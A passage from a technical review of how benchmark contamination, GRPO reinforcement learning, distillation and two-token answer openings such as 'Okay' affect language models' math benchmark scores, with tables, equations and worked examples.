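The full results include base and tuned versions of several models, which makes it possible to check whether the gains from tuning carry over to unseen problems:

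| Model | GSM8K, base → tuned | Change | GSM1k, base → tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.2 → 75.2 | +25.0 | 44.8 → 69.0 | +24.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.7 → 91.4 | +9.7 | 80.6 → 90.0 | +9.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 59.1 → 66.0 | +6.9 | 55.7 → 63.0 | +7.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 76.7 → 87.2 | +10.5 | 74.8 → 84.6 | +9.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.9 → 32.5 | −19.4 | 47.6 → 30.2 | −17.4 |

Llama-3-8B scored 5.4 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K before tuning and 6.2 points lower after it, so most of whatever inflated its GSM8K score was already in the base model. Memorised test questions therefore can't explain why the tuned version did so much better. The drop also depends on the prompt. With another common set of examples, it was only 2.3 points for the tuned model.

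Zhang, Da and colleagues tested contamination more directly by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the relation was loose. The base Mixtral-8x22B assigned the lowest probability of all the models and its tuned version assigned the highest, yet their accuracy dropped by nearly the same amount. The researchers conclude that contamination is only part of the cause. Developers who collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or who keep whichever version of a model scores best on it, could produce a similar drop without training on any test question.

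### Two problems in one

GSM1k has the same form as GSM8K, so a model that has only learned to handle that form would do well on both. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) kept the mathematics but changed the form by joining GSM8K problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first, called X, became a number in the second.

In the first problem of one pair, a third of 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those 9 are female, so the answer, X, is 6. In the second, Peter's locker is X cubic inches, a quarter the size of Zack's, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's. Zack's locker is therefore 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48.

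A model that solves the first problem in each pair with accuracy $S_1$ and the second with accuracy $S_2$ should solve about $S_1 \times S_2$ of the pairs, or 81% if both accuracies are 90%. Most models scored below $S_1 \times S_2$, especially small ones and those specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60% of the pairs.

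Hosseini and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of small and large models from the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. In the small models, tuning raised the GSM8K score much more than the score on question pairs. In the large models it generally did not, and sometimes the score on pairs rose more. They think that developers have tuned small models closely to GSM8K-style questions, and that small models learn skills that are less general from the same training.

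Part of the contrast is arithmetic. If tuning raises accuracy on single problems from $S$ to $S'$, the expected gain on pairs is

$$S'^2 - S^2 = (S' - S)(S' + S)$$

which is larger than the gain on single problems whenever $S + S'$ is above 1. With the GSM8K scores in the table above, Llama-3-70B should gain 10 points on single problems and 17 on pairs, so a larger gain on pairs is what one should expect from a strong model. But Llama-3-8B should gain 25 points on single problems and 31 on pairs. Its much smaller gain on pairs is a real shortfall, and it supports the view that tuning taught the small model something narrower than arithmetic reasoning.

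In a further experiment, Hosseini and colleagues tuned the base Gemma 2 27B on solutions to GSM8K's training problems. Its scores on GSM8K and on pairs of problems both rose for the first 100 steps. By step 400, the GSM8K score had risen further, but the score on pairs had fallen. Gemma 2 27B was one of the larger models, so size doesn't prevent this decline if the tuning data is narrow enough.

Nearly all outputs on the paired problems had an answer that the grader could find, so formatting caused few of the failures. Some models overlooked a detail such as "each" or "per month" in the first problem when a second followed it. Others solved the first problem but made a mistake on the second, although they could solve two unrelated problems in one prompt with little trouble. Most models also did about as well on GSM8K problems with a changed number as on the originals, which the researchers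 take as evidence against leaked test questions. This result rules out simple recall of answers, but a model that had memorized the steps of a solution could still apply them to a new number.

### Qwen and the questions in MATH-500

The clearest evidence of contamination in a base model comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tests it by giving a model the first part of a question and letting it continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the untuned Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of a MATH-500 question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question. These are the percentages of questions that each base model completed word for word from the first 60%:

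| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. The Qwen models could complete partial questions from the 2024 AIME but none from the 2025 one, which took place after their release. If they were only guessing well, they would have completed some of the 2025 questions too, so they must have been trained on many of the older ones.

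It is harder to tell how much this raised their scores. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer 53.6% of the time. It solves 72.2% of the complete questions. If it solved the questions it completed exactly at the same rate, they would account for only about 39 of those 53.6 points. Nearly exact completions may account for some of the rest. The model may also do better than usual on questions it remembers, as it would if it had also seen their solutions. But it also did well on LiveMathBench and AIME 2025, so memory can't fully explain its performance.

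Comparing base and tuned Qwen models on MATH-500 may understate the benefit of tuning, because the base model already scores high on questions in its training data, leaving little room for improvement.

Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that further training improved Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score even when the rewards for its answers were random. They proposed that this training brings out useful habits from pretraining, such as working through a problem in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* instead attributes the gains to remembered answers, because random rewards brought no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic. But that arithmetic offers little opportunity to use those habits, so the result does not rule out Shao and colleagues' explanation. The completed questions are evidence of contamination whichever explanation is right.

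## 2025–2026: reinforcement learning applied directly to base models

Shao and colleagues' random rewards were a variation on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In the usual version, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code, and the result sets the reward. This method needs neither the written solutions used in SFT nor the human rankings used in RLHF. DeepSeek made it famous in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which was trained directly from a base model without instruction tuning. Comparing R1-Zero with its base model therefore shows the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

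### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between two tags. R1-Zero therefore learned a format without examples to copy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One step works like this:

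1. Sample a group of $G$ answers to the same question from the current model.
2. Give each answer a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by the standard deviation, which gives each answer's advantage: $$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$
4. Adjust the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

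Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, the figures are 0.58 and −1.73, so a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one. In simplified form, the parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

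where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y_i$ to question $q$. SFT also raises the log-probability of an answer, but someone else supplies that answer. GRPO uses only the model's own attempts.

If all eight answers that GRPO samples for a question are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing about the question from the rewards. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right. With GRPO, a model therefore learns mainly from problems it can already solve sometimes, although it may start to solve harder ones as it improves.

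R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, or from about 5 of the 30 questions to about 21. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts these results and also reports a score of 86.7% for a majority vote over many answers. The starting score may understate the base model's ability, since the wrong prompt can greatly lower a base model's score.

R1-Zero also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps without being programmed to. Length alone is a poor sign of better reasoning, because Liu, Chen and colleagues found a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers grow longer during training. R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek combined SFT with reinforcement learning to make its successor, R1, which scored 79.8% according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

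### One attempt and 256 attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. Most of their mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that trained Qwen2.5 and Llama base models on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct answers. They gave the base and trained models the same prompt, temperature and token limit, which avoids the uneven sampling in Munjal and colleagues' study. The prompt had no solved examples, so if anything it favoured the trained models.

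The trained models won with one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then usually overtook them. Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, using GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 problems from a competition collection called Omni-MATH. These are the scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500, in per cent:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
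|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 450 steps of training, the model solved about 43 fewer Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts than before. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same pattern with fine-tuning in 2021. But the loss after 150 steps was less than one percentage point, and models trained with three of the five other algorithms Yue and colleagues tried scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. Their statement that base models consistently overtake trained ones is therefore a little too strong.

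Yue and colleagues found that, on the 2024 AIME, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The trained model's less varied output only partly explained its narrower coverage. When the researchers raised its temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still fell behind the base model when both had many attempts.

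They conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model and that reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more frequent. They also support this with the finding that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had tuned on solutions from R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek had found something similar at 32 billion parameters, where a model tuned on R1's solutions scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for one trained by reinforcement learning. Imitation data had done little for reasoning in Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 study, but their ChatGPT conversations contained far less worked mathematics than R1's solutions.

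### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples for each AIME problem, and a program that guessed at random that many times would have a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once. Language models don't guess at random, but with so many attempts, some right answers may come from bad reasoning.

To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that the model could guess, the base model had sound solutions to five of six problems and the trained model to four of six. These results count against guessing as the main explanation, though the AIME sample is tiny.

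One of the base model's solutions that they print as correct contains errors. In the problem, all 900 residents own a bag of candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a spade. Of the residents, 437 own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four. If $X$ is that number, then 2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3$X$ = 900, which gives 73. The model set up the right equation but added up the possessions to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 468 to 805 instead of 905. It still got 73 because both sums are 100 too low and one is subtracted from the other.

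Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, modified pass@k to count an answer only if its reasoning was also sound. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 checked each solution several times. Wen and colleagues compared the base Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's release. There was little difference on MATH-500 and a set of AMC problems, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva.

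They also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound solution ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the same chance for a faulty one, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\bar{A}_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{faulty}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

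With $p$ = 0.2, $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.1, these come to 1.46 and −0.36. Sound reasoning gains on average whenever it is more likely than faulty reasoning to lead to the right answer. But a faulty solution that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed reasoning.

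The stricter measure depends on the checker, which may favour the explicit style of models trained like R1. The checker also tested whether the reasoning was complete, so a base model could fail for skipping steps even if its method was valid. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of the checker's results on difficult problems by hand. Their result is good evidence that the trained model writes sound solutions more often, but weaker evidence that the base model could not write them at all. Still, the trained model's lead persists over 1,024 attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new.

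### When the training does extend a model's reach

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly which problems were in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by pretraining 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to problems in different ranges of difficulty, and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

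On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues' account would predict. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than in pretraining, so that the base model could still solve some of them. Training worked less well when the problems were already familiar or too hard for the model to solve any.

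After reinforcement learning, a model that had learned arithmetic from stories about zoo animals could apply it to stories about schools, but only if pretraining had included some simple school problems. About 1% of the data was enough. Adding a mid-training stage beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems with the same amount of computation.

This reconciles many of the conflicting results. GSM8K and MATH resemble problems that recent base models saw often in pretraining or mid-training, so reinforcement learning adds little beyond reliability on these tests. However, the models in this experiment were tiny and trained only on arithmetic. A 14-operation problem also uses the same operations as a 10-operation one, so the new ability was getting a longer chain of steps right.

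Cai and colleagues used a similar idea on full-sized models. They took problems that a model solved only after many attempts or failed to solve in 256, and had a teacher write solutions to 20 of them. They tuned the model on these solutions, applied GRPO, and repeated the process three times. On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. At least three of the five starting models were already tuned, although the paper calls them all base models. The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the gain is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger one.

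### Better answers without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good solutions more frequent, choosing better among the base model's solutions should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with an algorithm that repeatedly revises an answer using only the base model's probabilities. It is designed to sample from a sharpened distribution, in which answers that were already probable become more probable.

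Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model has six possible answers that begin with "The", each with a probability of 10%, and one that begins with "Okay", with a probability of 40%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them gives the "Okay" answer 73%. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares and rescales the probabilities of the first tokens, which are 60% for "The" and 40% for "Okay", so "Okay" gets only 31%. Sharpening whole answers can therefore favour a less likely first word that leads to a more certain solution.

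On MATH-500, HumanEval and GPQA, Karan and Du's method nearly matched reinforcement learning and sometimes beat it. It needed no training data and no program to check answers, and its repeated samples were more varied than those from models trained with reinforcement learning. However, it requires extra computation for every answer.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues instead steered base models from inside the network, with timing taken from thinking models. This closed up to 91% of the gap between the base and thinking models on GSM8K and MATH-500, across three base models and four thinking models. They intervened at only 12% of tokens and did not change any parameters, but the method relies on a model that has already had the extra training.

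### Two opening tokens

An even smaller intervention can have a similar effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues fixed the first two tokens of the answer and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, they were "Alright" and a comma.

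The researchers found the openings without looking at correct answers. They took 30 problems from MATH's training set and searched for the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was most likely to write. For each opening, they sampled 16 solutions per problem and measured how much the final answers disagreed, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_a \hat{p}(a)\log_2 \hat{p}(a)$$

where $\hat{p}(a)$ is the share of samples that gave answer $a$. If all 16 agree, $H$ is 0 bits, and if they split evenly between two answers it is 1 bit. They chose the opening with the lowest average, after excluding any that led to many more missing answers. For Olmo, the chosen opening reduced the entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. When they later tried 500 openings on MATH-500, only seven did better, by at most 1.1 points.

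The table shows scores for the base models with and without the opening, and for versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Scores are pass@1 in per cent, averaged over 32 samples per problem.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B | With opening | After RL | Qwen3-14B | With opening | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
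| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On MATH-500, a two-token opening raised both models' scores as much as full reinforcement learning did. But it lowered Qwen3-14B's HumanEval score by almost 4 points, perhaps because the researchers had chosen it using mathematics problems. On the AIME, the hardest of these tests, Olmo still scored clearly higher with reinforcement learning than with the opening.

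The opening lengthened Olmo's answers from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but this does not explain the gain. Some other openings produced answers about twice as long as those with "Okay" and scored below the ordinary base model. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues cut answers off at the same length, the opening helped at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

### Where the trained and base models differ

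To find what reinforcement learning had changed, the researchers gave the trained and base models the same text and compared their predictions for the next token. At each position they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{RL}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{RL}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The divergence was highest at the first two positions and small afterwards. Training raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 14% to 65% and that of Qwen's from 4% to 58%.

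Small differences later in the text could still matter, as in Lin and colleagues' token comparison of 2023. Wang, Dravid and colleagues dealt with this by having one model start an answer and the other finish it. These are Olmo-3-7B's scores on MATH-500:

| Who writes the opening | Who writes the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7 |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7 |
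| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1 |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7 |

The base model did as well as the trained model when given the trained model's opening, and the trained model did hardly better than the base model without that opening. The researchers also recovered most of the gain by changing a single matrix in the base model's last layer so that the model would usually write the opening itself. On this test, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have taught these models a better way to begin.

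That habit can depend on the prompt used in training. After reinforcement learning, the larger Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with its training prompt but 54.3% with another ordinary prompt. Adding a similar opening under the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%.

A developer's full tuning can add more than the openings do. The Allen Institute's own tuned versions of Olmo-3-7B scored 92.1% and 96.5% on MATH-500, while the base model reached 77.9% with its opening. None of the openings tested helped Llama-3.1-8B, and the best one added only 2 or 3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which usually writes out solutions anyway.

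### Why "Okay" works, and how "chicken" came to

The word "Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. To test whether this link causes the effect, Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data. They then ran the mid-training twice from the same starting point, once with the original text and once with the edited text.

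With a blank line and "Chicken" as the opening, the model trained on the original text scored 2.4% on MATH-500. On one factoring problem, it made up a different problem about boxes of chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited text scored 37.2% and solved the factoring problem. With the same edit applied to the full 100-billion-token mix, "Chicken" reached 76.9%, slightly above the 75.1% for "Okay". The model still used "chicken" for the bird and the food in other contexts.

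"Okay" still worked as an opening after the edit, probably because the model had learned the link before mid-training. However, the model almost never began with "Okay" unprompted. To break the link, the researchers also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short question-and-answer documents. The model then tended to follow "Okay" with an unrelated question, and it scored 0.2% with that opening, compared with 26.7% with no opening supplied.

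When the training data had "duck duck goose" in place of "step by step", "Think duck duck goose" raised MATH-500 accuracy about as much as "Think step by step" did. A phrase that describes no method of reasoning can therefore trigger reasoning if the two appear together often enough in the training data. The effect may be unusually strong in Olmo and SmolLM3, the two models tested, because machine-written traces in their data repeat the same openings so often.

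### Tests that branch over the first token

For Olmo-3-7B, a full stop followed by a blank line is on average the second most probable first token. "Okay" was the most probable token after it on all 100 problems that Wang, Dravid and colleagues checked. One of the ten branches in chain-of-thought decoding will therefore usually begin with the opening that reinforcement learning favours.

A test that branches only the base model, as Munjal and colleagues' did, thus gives that model much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without the training. The resulting score shows what the model can do from a good start, but not how it would usually answer. A fairer test would use separate problems to choose an opening for each model, then report each model's scores with and without its opening.

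Ordinary repeated sampling has a milder version of the same effect. About 28% of Olmo's unaided answers on MATH-500 began with the effective opening. If every attempt had that chance, ten attempts would include at least one such answer 96% of the time. This may be part of the reason that base models' scores climb so steeply with more attempts in Yue and colleagues' results:

| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@16 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 |
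|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.2 | 94.0 | 12.0 | 51.9 |
| Base model with opening | 77.9 | 95.4 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| After RL | 75.0 | 97.6 | 35.2 | 68.6 |

On MATH-500, allowing 16 attempts removes nearly all the difference that the opening makes. On the AIME, the trained model still leads the base model with its opening by 12 points. That is fewer than four of 30 problems, but the trained model's lead on the 2025 exam was about the same size. The base model might catch up with hundreds of attempts, but this study did not test that.

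### Small amounts of training and the size of the model

Large models need little training to reason better, which is further evidence for elicitation. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on just 29 of R1's reasoning traces substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of other traces. They apparently learned what such reasoning looks like but could not use it to solve problems.

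The larger model also improved substantially with a minimal form of LoRA that trained only 0.03% as many parameters, so its greater room for learning does not explain the difference. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes a way to teach models to solve GSM8K problems by training as few as 13 parameters. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters. The paper suggests that the knowledge may already be in the model, so only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers.

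The models in the 29-trace study were already instruction-tuned, so the study measures what a few traces add to a tuned model, not the total improvement over a base model. Small models can learn to reason from such traces. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model, also trained on R1's solutions, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, but DeepSeek's training set had about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them for reasoning.
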